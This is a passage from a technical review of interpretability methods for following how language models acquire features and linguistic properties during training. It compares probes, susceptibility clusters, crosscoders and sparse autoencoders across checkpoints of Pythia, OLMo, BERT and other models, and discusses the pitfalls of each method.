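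As another check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of recurring patterns in a model's activations. They counted a match when a feature was unusually active on the tokens in a cluster but not on those in a random selection of other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. The features came from the 70-million-parameter Pythia because none were available for the smaller model, so some clusters may lack a match only because the models differ. Some matches may also show very little, since a feature that responds to the word "will" would match a cluster made up of that word, whatever the model does with it.

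The match rate doesn't show that each cluster is a mode of the text either, because the true modes are unknown and researchers can't compare the clusters with them. The expansion over modes could explain the clusters, but so could other accounts in which the model handles similar predictions in similar ways. Michaud and colleagues, for instance, found comparable clusters using gradients and interpreted them as discrete skills. The clustering also puts each token in only one of the 510 clusters, even when the token follows several patterns.

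Most of the detailed results so far come from models with 3 or 14 million parameters. Gordon and colleagues found that the clusters from Pythia 14M stayed much more cohesive than random groups when measured with susceptibilities from other Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched the larger models directly, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, although larger models should have learned more patterns. They suggest that sampling may be less accurate in larger models, or that responding to more patterns at once may blur the clusters. Murfet co-wrote all of this research on LLC stages, text modes and susceptibilities, so replications by other groups would be valuable.

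Gordon and colleagues also don't say when the model learned each pattern, since they applied their clustering only to the fully trained model. To find out, they would need to repeat the measurements at many checkpoints. Baker and colleagues put the cost of measuring all the attention heads at one checkpoint at about $2,000 for the 410-million-parameter Pythia and $5,000 for the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Measuring twenty checkpoints of the larger model would cost about $100,000. Their preliminary work suggests that a smaller selection of heads might be enough, which would lower the cost.

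## Probing classifiers applied at successive checkpoints

To use a probe, researchers first pick a property, such as whether a word is a noun, and then test whether a small classifier can predict it from the model's activations. A rise in the probe's score is therefore evidence about that specific property, unlike a fall in the loss. With trajectory modes, LLC plateaus and clusters of susceptibilities, researchers measure first and work out afterwards what the model learned.

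### Building a probe and repeating it

Suppose we want to know when a model starts to represent parts of speech. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on, and set some of them aside for testing.
2. Run the sentences through one checkpoint and save each word's activation vector from a chosen layer. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
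3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the vectors. A linear probe gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and picks the class with the highest score.
4. Measure how often the probe is right on the test sentences.
5. Repeat with a new probe at every checkpoint.

The probe's scores across checkpoints form a curve for a single property. Some researchers report accuracy, and others report macro-F1, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones.

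The model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain information that the text lacks. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the question is how the model organises information it already has. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, likewise treat a probe's score as a measure of how easy the information is to extract. Ease of extraction depends on the probe as well as the model.

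### How the threshold and the probe change the date

Suppose the property is whether a verb agrees with its subject, and each activation vector has three entries. The first, a, is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the second, b, encodes the verb's number in the same way. The two words agree when ab = 1. The untrained network's activations already contain a and b, because each depends on a single word. The signal in the third entry, c, develops gradually during training. At step t, c equals (t/1,000) × ab plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

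Neither a nor b predicts agreement by itself, so a linear probe fitted by logistic regression ignores them and relies on the sign of c. A probe with a hidden layer can compute |a + b|, which is 2 when the words agree and 0 when they don't.

| Step | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 500 | 69% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 1,500 | 93% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 100% |

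With the linear probe, agreement counts as learned at step 500 if the threshold is 60%, and at step 2,000 if it is 95%. With the more powerful probe, it counts as learned at step 0, before any training, because the probe itself learns to compute agreement.

In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues found that probes with a hidden layer scored far higher than linear ones even on an untrained network. Those probes therefore could not show the model's progress, so the researchers used linear probes.

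A threshold also doesn't show when learning began. Evanson, Lakretz and King point out in *Language acquisition* (2023) that a skill that improves slowly from the first step can cross a threshold at the same time as one that starts late and improves quickly.

### The first studies, on BERT and RoBERTa

Liu and colleagues retrained RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in hidden words, for a million updates and tested about 62 checkpoints. Their linear probes predicted linguistic labels such as parts of speech, the names of people and organisations, and grammatical dependencies between words. They report that 97% of the overall improvement came within the first 20% of the updates.

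They define a slightly different measure, the number of updates needed to reach 97% of the best score. If a probe starts at 60% and peaks at 90%, it passes this mark at 87.3%, after 91% of the improvement. Their tests of the model's outputs reached the mark later than the probes did. Grammar tests took 36% of the updates, and most tests of facts and common sense took more than half. Scores on reasoning tests mostly showed no stable improvement. Part of the difference between grammar and facts could therefore come from the switch between probes and output tests.

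*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021) used probes for all its tasks and trained RoBERTa for hundreds of passes over a much smaller collection of text. Probes for parts of speech and sentence structure came close to their best scores after 30 to 60 passes, while probes for named entities and semantic roles (who did what to whom) kept improving after that. This is better evidence that syntax becomes easy to decode before some aspects of meaning.

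Voloshina, Serikov and Shavrina (2022), in *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?*, compared a version of BERT with a small T5, a model that reads one text and writes another. They used eight probing tasks and four output tests, covering word forms, syntax and the links between sentences. Most scores had stopped rising by 600,000 steps. They also trained probes on shuffled labels as a baseline. One of BERT's two highest scores was for detecting whether the subject has a person marker, but the shuffled baseline did equally well, so the score is no evidence that the model learned anything about person. A shuffled baseline can score this well when one label is much more common than the other, because a probe that always gives the common label will usually be right.

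Estimates of when a model learns something became much earlier once researchers looked more closely at the start of training. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) studied five BERT training runs of 2 million steps each. The first public checkpoint after the start was at step 20,000, when many probes were already near their final scores. The researchers therefore retrained the first part of each run and saved 29 more checkpoints from each, bringing the total to 290 models. On most of their nine tasks, scores rose fastest between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 0.5% of training.

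The choice of threshold matters here too. Probes for parts of speech and topic had passed 90% of their final scores by about step 10,000. Probes for dependencies between words and for coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) didn't level off until around step 100,000.

### Pythia and OLMo checkpoints

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later applied the method from *Subspace Chronicles* to models that predict the next token, using ten runs of each of the smaller Pythia models. Scores on seven linguistic tasks again began to improve at around step 1,000 and rose quickly until step 10,000. The timing was very similar across model sizes and random seeds, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

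Pythia's timing matches BERT's in training steps but not in amount of text. Ten thousand steps cover about 21 billion tokens for Pythia, while Müller-Eberstein and colleagues count only 133 million for BERT. The two models also differ in architecture and task, so it isn't clear why the step numbers match.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and Pythia 6.9B for inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense or a noun is plural. Probe accuracy was already high at the earliest checkpoints they tested and improved only slightly afterwards.

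Properties that depend on the particular text can take much longer to become decodable. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia models six invented word pairs, such as "lock" with "balance" and "mutex" with "queue", followed by distracting tokens and then a question about one of the first words. The pairings changed on every trial, so the probe couldn't memorise which word goes with which. Guessing among the six answers would score 17%. In the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, probe accuracy rose during training to well above this level. In the models with 160 and 410 million, it showed no clear rise and ended near or below 17%.

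### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe has its own parameters and learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed without much help from the model's training. For example, "dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can recognise the word from the activations can memorise its label. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probes on untrained networks scored over 60% macro-F1 on parts of speech and coreference. The simplest precaution is therefore to subtract the step 0 score from each later score, or to divide each later score by it.

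A control task measures memorisation more directly. Researchers give every word a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. They then compute

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real labels}-\text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

If a probe gets 95% on the real labels and 50% on random ones, its selectivity is 45 percentage points. Hewitt and Liang introduced this method in 2019, and Li and Subramani applied it to 25 finished models. Selectivity was about 40 to 60 points for inflection but close to zero for a word's lexeme, the dictionary entry that "walk" and "walked" share. The probes identified lexemes well in early layers, but they learned arbitrary labels almost as well. The random-label control is very strict for lexemes because naming the lexeme is nearly the same task as recognising the word.

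Accuracy and selectivity can move in opposite directions during training. In OLMo 2 and Pythia, accuracy on lexemes tended to fall while selectivity slowly rose, so the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about whether the models were losing or gaining information about lexemes. Accuracy on the random labels must have fallen even faster than accuracy on lexemes, so individual words were probably becoming harder to tell apart.

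This result also weakens a common defence of simple probes. Nikoulina and colleagues argue that if the same kind of probe is used on vectors of the same size, differences in score must come from the model. That is true, but the scores may differ because some activations help the probe memorise more, rather than because they represent the property better.

Description-length probes include the cost of memorising in the score. Imagine sending the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. We could send a probe, plus enough extra information to correct its predictions. The total length in bits is

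$$L=-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\sum_{x,y}\log_2 p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]+\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\gamma)$$

The first term is the code length of the labels y, given the activations x and a probe with weights θ. The second is the code length of the probe itself, measured by how far the fitted distribution of weights, β, is from a standard distribution, γ, which favours weights close to zero.

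Without a probe, 1,000 labels from two equally common classes take 1,000 bits to encode. A simple probe might take 100 bits to describe and give every correct label a probability of 90%, while a complicated one might take 900 bits and give every correct label a probability of 99%.

| | Cost of the labels | Cost of the probe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 152 bits | 100 bits | 252 bits |
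| Complicated probe | 14 bits | 900 bits | 914 bits |

The complicated probe predicts better but gives a much longer code. Müller-Eberstein et al. and van der Wal et al. both compare the code length at each checkpoint with the length for the untrained network. In BERT, the code for parts of speech kept getting shorter after the ordinary score, macro-F1, had levelled off, so the information was still becoming easier to extract.

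Some labels are easy to guess from individual words, so even a good baseline for the probe doesn't solve every problem. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Each probe had to tell apart two versions of a sentence. In some pairs, one version contained a morally loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In others, the moral difference depended on context, as with lying to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The table compares the probes with a classifier that uses only which words are in the sentence and doesn't use the model.

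| What the probe detects | Accuracy from words alone | First checkpoint with 70% probe accuracy | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Positive or negative adjectives | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral difference that depends on context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Correct or incorrect syntax | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The dates fall in the same order as the word-only scores, so the order could reflect how easy each dataset is. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't treat it as proof that the model learned loaded words before moral context. The third date is also imprecise, since it was step 4,000 or step 7,000 depending on how the sentences were divided into training and test sets.

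A transfer test gives stronger evidence that the model represents the moral difference in context. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of the four types of context sentence and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of the decisive words. This makes the probe's score much harder to explain by memorised words. In the finished model, the probe scored 85% and the word-only classifier 60%. The probe's transfer score was at chance at step 0, passed 70% by step 3,000, and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000. The date assigned to this learning still depends on the threshold.

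A probe that already scores 95% also has little room to improve, and the probe for loaded words reached this level by step 4,000. To look for later changes, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and measured how much it took to bring the probe's accuracy below 60%. This amount fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. Most of the drop came from the scale of the activations rather than a more fragile representation, because a fixed amount of noise does more damage when the activations are small. After adjusting for their size, the figures were 13.8 and 15.0.

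### Information that the model doesn't use

Other probes, like Xun's, have decoded information that a model didn't seem to use. *Before the Choice* cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues, which found that probes can score highly on properties the model doesn't need for its task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* gives an example from a vision model that counts objects. A probe could read the count from the final-layer activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations had no effect on the model's answer.

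*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features a probe relies on with those the model relies on. It splits the activations into features and ranks them by their weight in the probe and, separately, by their effect on the model's output. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the output much more often than removing the same number that ranked high only on the probe's list.

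Amnesic probing tests for use by removing a property from the activations. One method is nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the part of every activation vector that the probe relies on.
3. Train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Check whether the model's predictions have become worse.

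Suppose the first two entries of a vector both show whether a noun is plural. If the first probe relies only on the first entry, setting that entry to zero leaves the information in the second. The next round removes it from there too.

According to Nikoulina and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues (2021) used this approach on BERT and found that parts of speech, dependencies and named entities mattered for predicting hidden words, but phrase boundaries did not. A probe might decode all of these properties, so this result is more informative than a list of probe scores.

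The size of the damage is harder to interpret. Nikoulina and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound on the increase in loss, which grows with the share of the text's information that the labels carry. A detailed set of 50 part-of-speech tags carries more information than a simple set of 17, so removing it should do more harm even if the model has no special mechanism for the detailed tags. The projection also leaves behind any label information that a linear probe can't find, and it can remove other information that shares a direction with the labels.

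These removal experiments used finished models. Researchers have to intervene at several checkpoints to find out when a model begins to use information. Xun, whose probes were almost perfect at step 1,000, also used AUROC to measure how well the models' own output scores separated right from wrong answers. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, step 143,000. Step 1,000 was the earliest checkpoint Xun tested, so these results don't show how much of the probes' success came from training.

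In Xun's experiments, pushing the activations along the probe's direction rarely had a clear effect. In four of the five cases where it did, all early in training, it made the answers worse. Ravulapalli and Chadha had more success with their six word pairs. On trials that the model got wrong, they pushed its activations away from the wrong answer and towards either the correct answer, the answer that the probe had decoded, or a random direction. The table shows the share of errors that each push corrected in Pythia 1.4B.

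| Step | Towards the correct answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |

At step 8,000, the later layers could already respond to a push towards the correct answer, but pushing towards the probe's answer helped much less. Someone who tested only the probe's answer might conclude that the activations gained their influence late in training. In Pythia 6.9B, however, pushes towards the correct answer also became more effective, correcting 46% of errors at step 8,000 and 87% at step 143,000.

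The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of push. Xun added a vector of fixed length, while Ravulapalli and Chadha moved the activations by half their own length. Xun tried several strengths and found no effect in most cases, so a weak push may be only part of the explanation. Even a successful push shows only that the model can respond to a direction, not that it relies on that direction in normal operation.

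It also matters how success is measured. Li and Subramani pushed activations from one inflection towards another and counted a success when their own probe's prediction changed. This shows that the push affects the probe, but not that it would make the model write a different word.

### Fresh probes and transferred probes

Most checkpoint studies train a new probe at each checkpoint. This tests whether the information is available, whereas applying an earlier probe to a later checkpoint tests whether the information is still in the same form. Suppose a model encodes whether a noun is plural in the first entry of its activations at step 10,000 and in the second entry at step 20,000. New probes would score 100% at both checkpoints, but the probe trained at step 10,000 would do no better than guessing when applied at step 20,000.

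A network can keep changing how it represents a property long after the probe's score has settled. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured the angle between the directions that probes used at neighbouring checkpoints, from 0° (the same directions) to 90° (right angles). The angle was about 45° between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and still 5 to 20° at the end of training. Some of this movement might come from the probes rather than the network, since training a probe can produce any of several directions that predict the labels equally well.

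Other evidence shows that the activations themselves change during training. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) fitted a description of one layer of Pythia 70M at step 3,000 and tested it at step 143,000. The explained variance was −0.86, which is worse than predicting the average activation every time. After a rotation to align the two checkpoints, it rose to 0.73, compared with 0.91 for a description fitted and tested at the same checkpoint. Much of the mismatch was therefore due to a change of coordinates.

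Rotating the activations doesn't always fully restore a probe's performance. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and rotation recovered about half of the lost performance. An affine map, which can also stretch and shift the activations, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. The researchers fitted the map to activations from both versions of the model on the same inputs, without labels. A failed transfer therefore doesn't show that the model has forgotten the information, which may still be there in another form.

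Some probes transfer well to later checkpoints. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict a model's success on benchmark questions. A probe trained at step 400,000 of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus still had an AUROC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. These probes predict task success instead of a linguistic label, and they start much later in training, so the result is compatible with rapid changes elsewhere.

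### What the labels leave out

Researchers can draw a probe curve only for a labelled property, and a single average for each task can hide differences between the labels within it. In BERT, probe performance on most parts of speech had levelled off by step 10,000, but performance on nouns continued to improve. Among named entities, performance improved for longer on people and organisations than on times and numbers. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that this is because new names keep appearing during training, whereas there are few new pronouns or determiners to learn.

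A probe's labels can also match more than one property of a sentence. In "the cat of the lady is hungry", both nouns are singular, so a probe for the grammatical number of the subject might be detecting the number of the nearest noun. Evanson and colleagues found this kind of shortcut in the outputs of small GPT-2 models, which did better than chance overall on the hardest agreement test, but not on sentences where the subject and the nearby noun differed in number.

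Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by including such sentences in the probe's test set, if they have thought of the alternative. They are less likely to prepare labels for a feature like the number of spaces before a token, which Wang and colleagues noticed only after mapping susceptibilities.

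## Features followed across checkpoints without labels

Gordon and colleagues compared their susceptibility clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders, which find patterns in a model's activations without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each activation vector from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that activity and adds up the results. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is most active and try to name what those passages have in common.

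Sparse autoencoders trained on different checkpoints produce separate dictionaries. Feature 300 in one might correspond to feature 9,000 in the next, or to nothing. A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to many checkpoints at once.

### How a crosscoder dates a feature

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted crosscoders to study training. For each token x, the crosscoder receives the activations a^t(x) from every checkpoint t. Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, but they all share one list of feature activities, f:

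$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\,a^t(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^t(x)=W_{\text{dec}}^{t}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}^{t}$$

The function σ sets weak activities to zero. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all the checkpoints and a penalty for using features:

$$\sum_t\left\lVert a^t(x)-\hat a^t(x)\right\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_t\sum_i\Omega\left(f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i^t\rVert\right)$$

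Here d_i^t is feature i's decoder vector at checkpoint t, and Ω is an increasing function. The penalty includes the vector's length because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the vectors. The penalty also keeps the vector short at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help with the reconstruction, so the vector's length over time is a record of the feature's history.

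Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activity of 2 on "teachers":

| Step | Decoder vector | Length | Contribution to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1,000 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 10,000 | (1, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) |
| 143,000 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (1.2, 0) |

A researcher would say that this feature appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, grew until about step 10,000 and then weakened. It also changed direction after step 1,000. Only the relative lengths of the feature's vectors across checkpoints are meaningful, because doubling its activity and halving every vector would give the same reconstruction.

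Ge and colleagues rescale each checkpoint's activations to the same average size, so the lengths are also relative to everything else in the activations. Early in the training of a GPT-2 model, large signals for each token's position dominated the activations and made the other features look weaker.

### A turning point around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B, with up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. They used 32 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. Some features were present in the randomly initialised network, weakened around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, though this timing is approximate because the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000. Once formed, these features usually lasted for more than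 60% of the checkpoints.

More complex features tended to peak later, but only weakly. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The correlation between this score and peak time was 0.31, so complexity accounts for about 10% of the variation in timing.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which are active when a pair of tokens starts to repeat, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This is surprisingly late, because induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' models had formed by the equivalent of about step 2,400 in Pythia. Differences between the models may explain the gap, but the heads may also form early and the model may later develop more specialised features that use their output.

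Ge and colleagues propose that training has a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase. In the first phase, the models' predictions quickly came to match the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and the loss approached the lowest possible for a predictor that uses only those frequencies. New features then formed, and their directions began to interfere less with one another, until the features of the 160M model filled about 70% of the available dimensions.

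The first phase agrees with the n-gram studies and with the first stage that Hoogland and colleagues found. It also shows that a model can learn without adding features to the dictionary. Predicting token pairs requires information about the current token, which a random network's activations already contain. The later layers only have to learn to turn that information into a prediction of the next token. A crosscoder on a middle layer could miss this learning entirely.

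### Which features affect the answers

A feature's presence doesn't show that the model uses it, as with information that a probe can decode. Ge and colleagues therefore estimated each feature's effect on particular tasks. For "The teachers near the desk", the task is to prefer "are" to "is". They compared this sentence, x, with a version x̃ that has a singular subject, and calculated

$$\left(f_i(x)-f_i(\tilde x)\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

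where m is the difference between the scores of the two verbs. If a feature's activity is 2 in the first sentence and 0 in the second, and m rises by 0.3 per unit of activity, the feature's estimated effect is 0.6. To make the estimate more accurate, they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two sentences.

In Pythia 160M, removing a few tens of the top features destroyed performance on this task, and keeping only those features restored it. Random features did much worse. Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the end of phrases such as "near the desk". Three features had the largest effect at different points in training, so the model kept changing how it did the task. On the task with Mary and John, removing the top features badly hurt performance, but keeping only those features didn't restore it.

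Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used fewer checkpoints and three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. They fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to pairs and triplets of checkpoints between which accuracy or activations had changed a lot. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total for all the checkpoints in the crosscoder. These are some of the shares for Pythia:

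| Feature, as labelled by the researchers | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model moves from detecting particular tokens to detecting grammatical categories. The table fits that trend, but the shares don't show when the model learned each feature. The preposition feature had almost no effect on verb agreement at 4 billion tokens, but the model could already have been using prepositions for other predictions. The feature for "man" mattered early and late but hardly at all in between. The shares also don't show whether a feature helped or hurt.

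To check the method, they removed features one at a time and measured the effects. In one comparison, between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.93 for their measure and 0.32 for relative decoder length. Their measure estimates the effect of such removals, so it should agree. The low correlation for decoder length is more informative because it shows that a feature can grow without becoming more important to a task. The gap was usually smaller in other comparisons, and decoder length did slightly better in a few of those for OLMo.

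In BLOOM, a multilingual language model, an early feature detected main verbs only in English, while others responded to relative pronouns in several languages. Accuracy levelled off by 55 billion tokens, but by 341 billion tokens the most important features for number agreement overlapped much more between languages, especially those written in Latin script.

The dictionaries leave out part of what the models do. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the triplet crosscoder's reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens and 0.54 nats at the end of training. The crosscoder could therefore easily miss something the final model learned.

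### Several histories for the same change

Even a perfect reconstruction can leave a feature's history uncertain. Suppose an early checkpoint marks "cats" and "dogs" as plural with a strength of 1 along some direction, and a later checkpoint also marks "men" and "mice". The table compares three dictionaries by the penalty from Bayazit and colleagues, which sums activity times decoder length. Each feature has an activity of 1 on its own words.

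| Features in the dictionary | Decoder length, early | Decoder length, later | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plurals | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Regular plurals / irregular plurals | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Regular plurals / all plurals | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 | 6 |

In the first dictionary, a general plural feature became stronger. In the second, the model kept its feature for regular plurals and added one for irregular plurals. In the third, the model replaced the old feature with a new one. The second and third fit equally well and have the same penalty, so the loss can't distinguish between them. The first fits less well but needs only one feature, so it becomes more likely when the dictionary is small.

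Ge and colleagues found a case of this in their largest dictionary for Pythia 160M, where three features all responded to long passages of repeated text but each existed during a different part of training. When they varied the dictionary's size from 6,144 to 98,304 features, larger dictionaries split the concept into more features, but after step 2,000 each checkpoint had almost exactly one of them. Someone who looked at just one of the three would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to recognise repetition late or had forgotten it. Ge and colleagues report that such splits are rare and mostly affect features that are active very often.

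They also trained probes at each checkpoint to predict whether a feature was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with decoder length, so longer vectors tended to go with information that was easier to decode. But the shared activities come from all the checkpoints together. A probe at an early checkpoint is therefore trained to predict a pattern that later checkpoints helped define, and it could miss an earlier version of the same feature.

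The overall timing was more reproducible than the histories of single features could be. Ge and colleagues found a similar turning point in two other training runs of Pythia 160M, in GPT-2, with a different collection of text, and with half as many checkpoints.

### A dictionary of the output layer

A model's last step multiplies its final activation vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and is also learned during training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one dictionary to every token's row at 32 checkpoints, which requires only the saved parameters. Here, a feature is a direction that the rows of a group of tokens share.

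In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the rows reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600. The result was the same in 20 of 21 dictionaries. OLMo 2 7B had its highest score at a similar fraction of training, but the peak wasn't clearly different from chance.

He and colleagues checked the timing without the dictionary by training probes on the rows of Pythia 160M. The probes looked for 35 broad categories of word, such as nouns for animals. Their median accuracy rose from 50% to 87% over training, and all 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000.

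The individual histories were much less stable. These are the shares of features with each kind of history in Pythia 1B, using the same checkpoints every time:

| Features in the dictionary | Strong early, then fading | Present throughout | Emerging late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 41% | 22% | 37% |
| 16,384 | 34% | 45% | 21% |
| 24,576 | 24% | 64% | 11% |

When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256 and refitted the largest dictionary, the share of fading features dropped from 24% to 0.02%. But fits to Pythia 160M that differed only in their random seed agreed to within about one percentage point, so repeating a fit with a new seed would not have shown how much the features' histories depend on other choices, such as which checkpoints to include. He and colleagues treat these shares only as a rough description.

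Their study also suggests why features and correct answers can appear at different points in training. At step 512 of Pythia 6.9B, a probe could identify almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was no better than chance. To test whether the output layer's learning speed matters, they trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of that layer (the unembedding matrix). The matrix's features typically peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate and step 32 with four times the rate. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Each setting had only one run, but the result suggests that an ability can show up in the answers earlier just because the output layer learns faster.

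### Matching separate dictionaries

Researchers can fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint and match the features afterwards, which avoids forcing one set of activities on every checkpoint. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues did this in *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) for four layers each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M at seven checkpoints. They matched features from consecutive checkpoints if their activities on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5.

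Stecher and colleagues then selected the features that persisted for at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, which left 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. By step 1,000, 73% of these features were present in the smaller model and 59% in the larger. They conclude that a lasting scaffold forms in the first 1% of training.

Part of this result follows from the selection, because a feature can't persist for four of the six checkpoints unless it appears by step 40,000. Features that last for all six must be present at the first, step 1,000, so finding all 37 of them there doesn't support the paper's claim that stricter criteria make the pattern stronger. About a third of the persistent features were also weakly active in the random network at step 0, so their presence at step 1,000 doesn't show that training created them.

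Removing all of these features at once gives evidence that they matter. For comparison, Stecher and colleagues removed similar numbers of other features. They ranked each feature by how many others were active mainly where it was active. The table shows the rise in loss in nats, with 95% intervals.

| Features removed | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
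| Same rank, less persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Lowest rank | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The persistent features clearly mattered most in the larger model. In the smaller one, the first two intervals overlap a lot.

A language model could label 32 of the 51 persistent features in Pythia 160M with medium or high confidence, but removing those 32 raised the loss by only 0.001 nats. Removing the other 19, many of which responded to fragments of characters or encoding errors, raised it by 0.91 nats, though with a very wide interval. Tracking only the features that are easy to name could therefore miss most of what the model depends on.

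A feature can also disappear from a dictionary without the model forgetting anything, as happened in layer 11 of the same model. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features there fell from 612 to 39, while the loss on new text kept falling. The layer's activations had become concentrated in far fewer dimensions, and the autoencoder could no longer represent them properly. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data only raised the number of active features at the final checkpoint from 37 to 38.

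### Random seeds and very large activations

Dictionaries fitted to the same activations can differ just because they start from different random values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites an earlier finding that only about 30% of features recurred in a second dictionary for Llama 3 8B. Important features recurred less often than random ones in GPT-2, where 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

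They trace this to a few extremely large activation values, which can make a single direction account for up to 99.9% of the variance. Suppose an activation is (100, 0). A dictionary can represent it with one feature along (1, 0), with an activity of 100. It can also use two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activity of 62.5, because their second entries cancel. Many other pairs also work, so each run can find a different one. Removing the first feature of this pair leaves (50, −37.5), and the leftover −37.5 can badly disrupt the network's output, which makes the removed feature look important.

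A dominant direction also makes the reconstruction look better than it is. One dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

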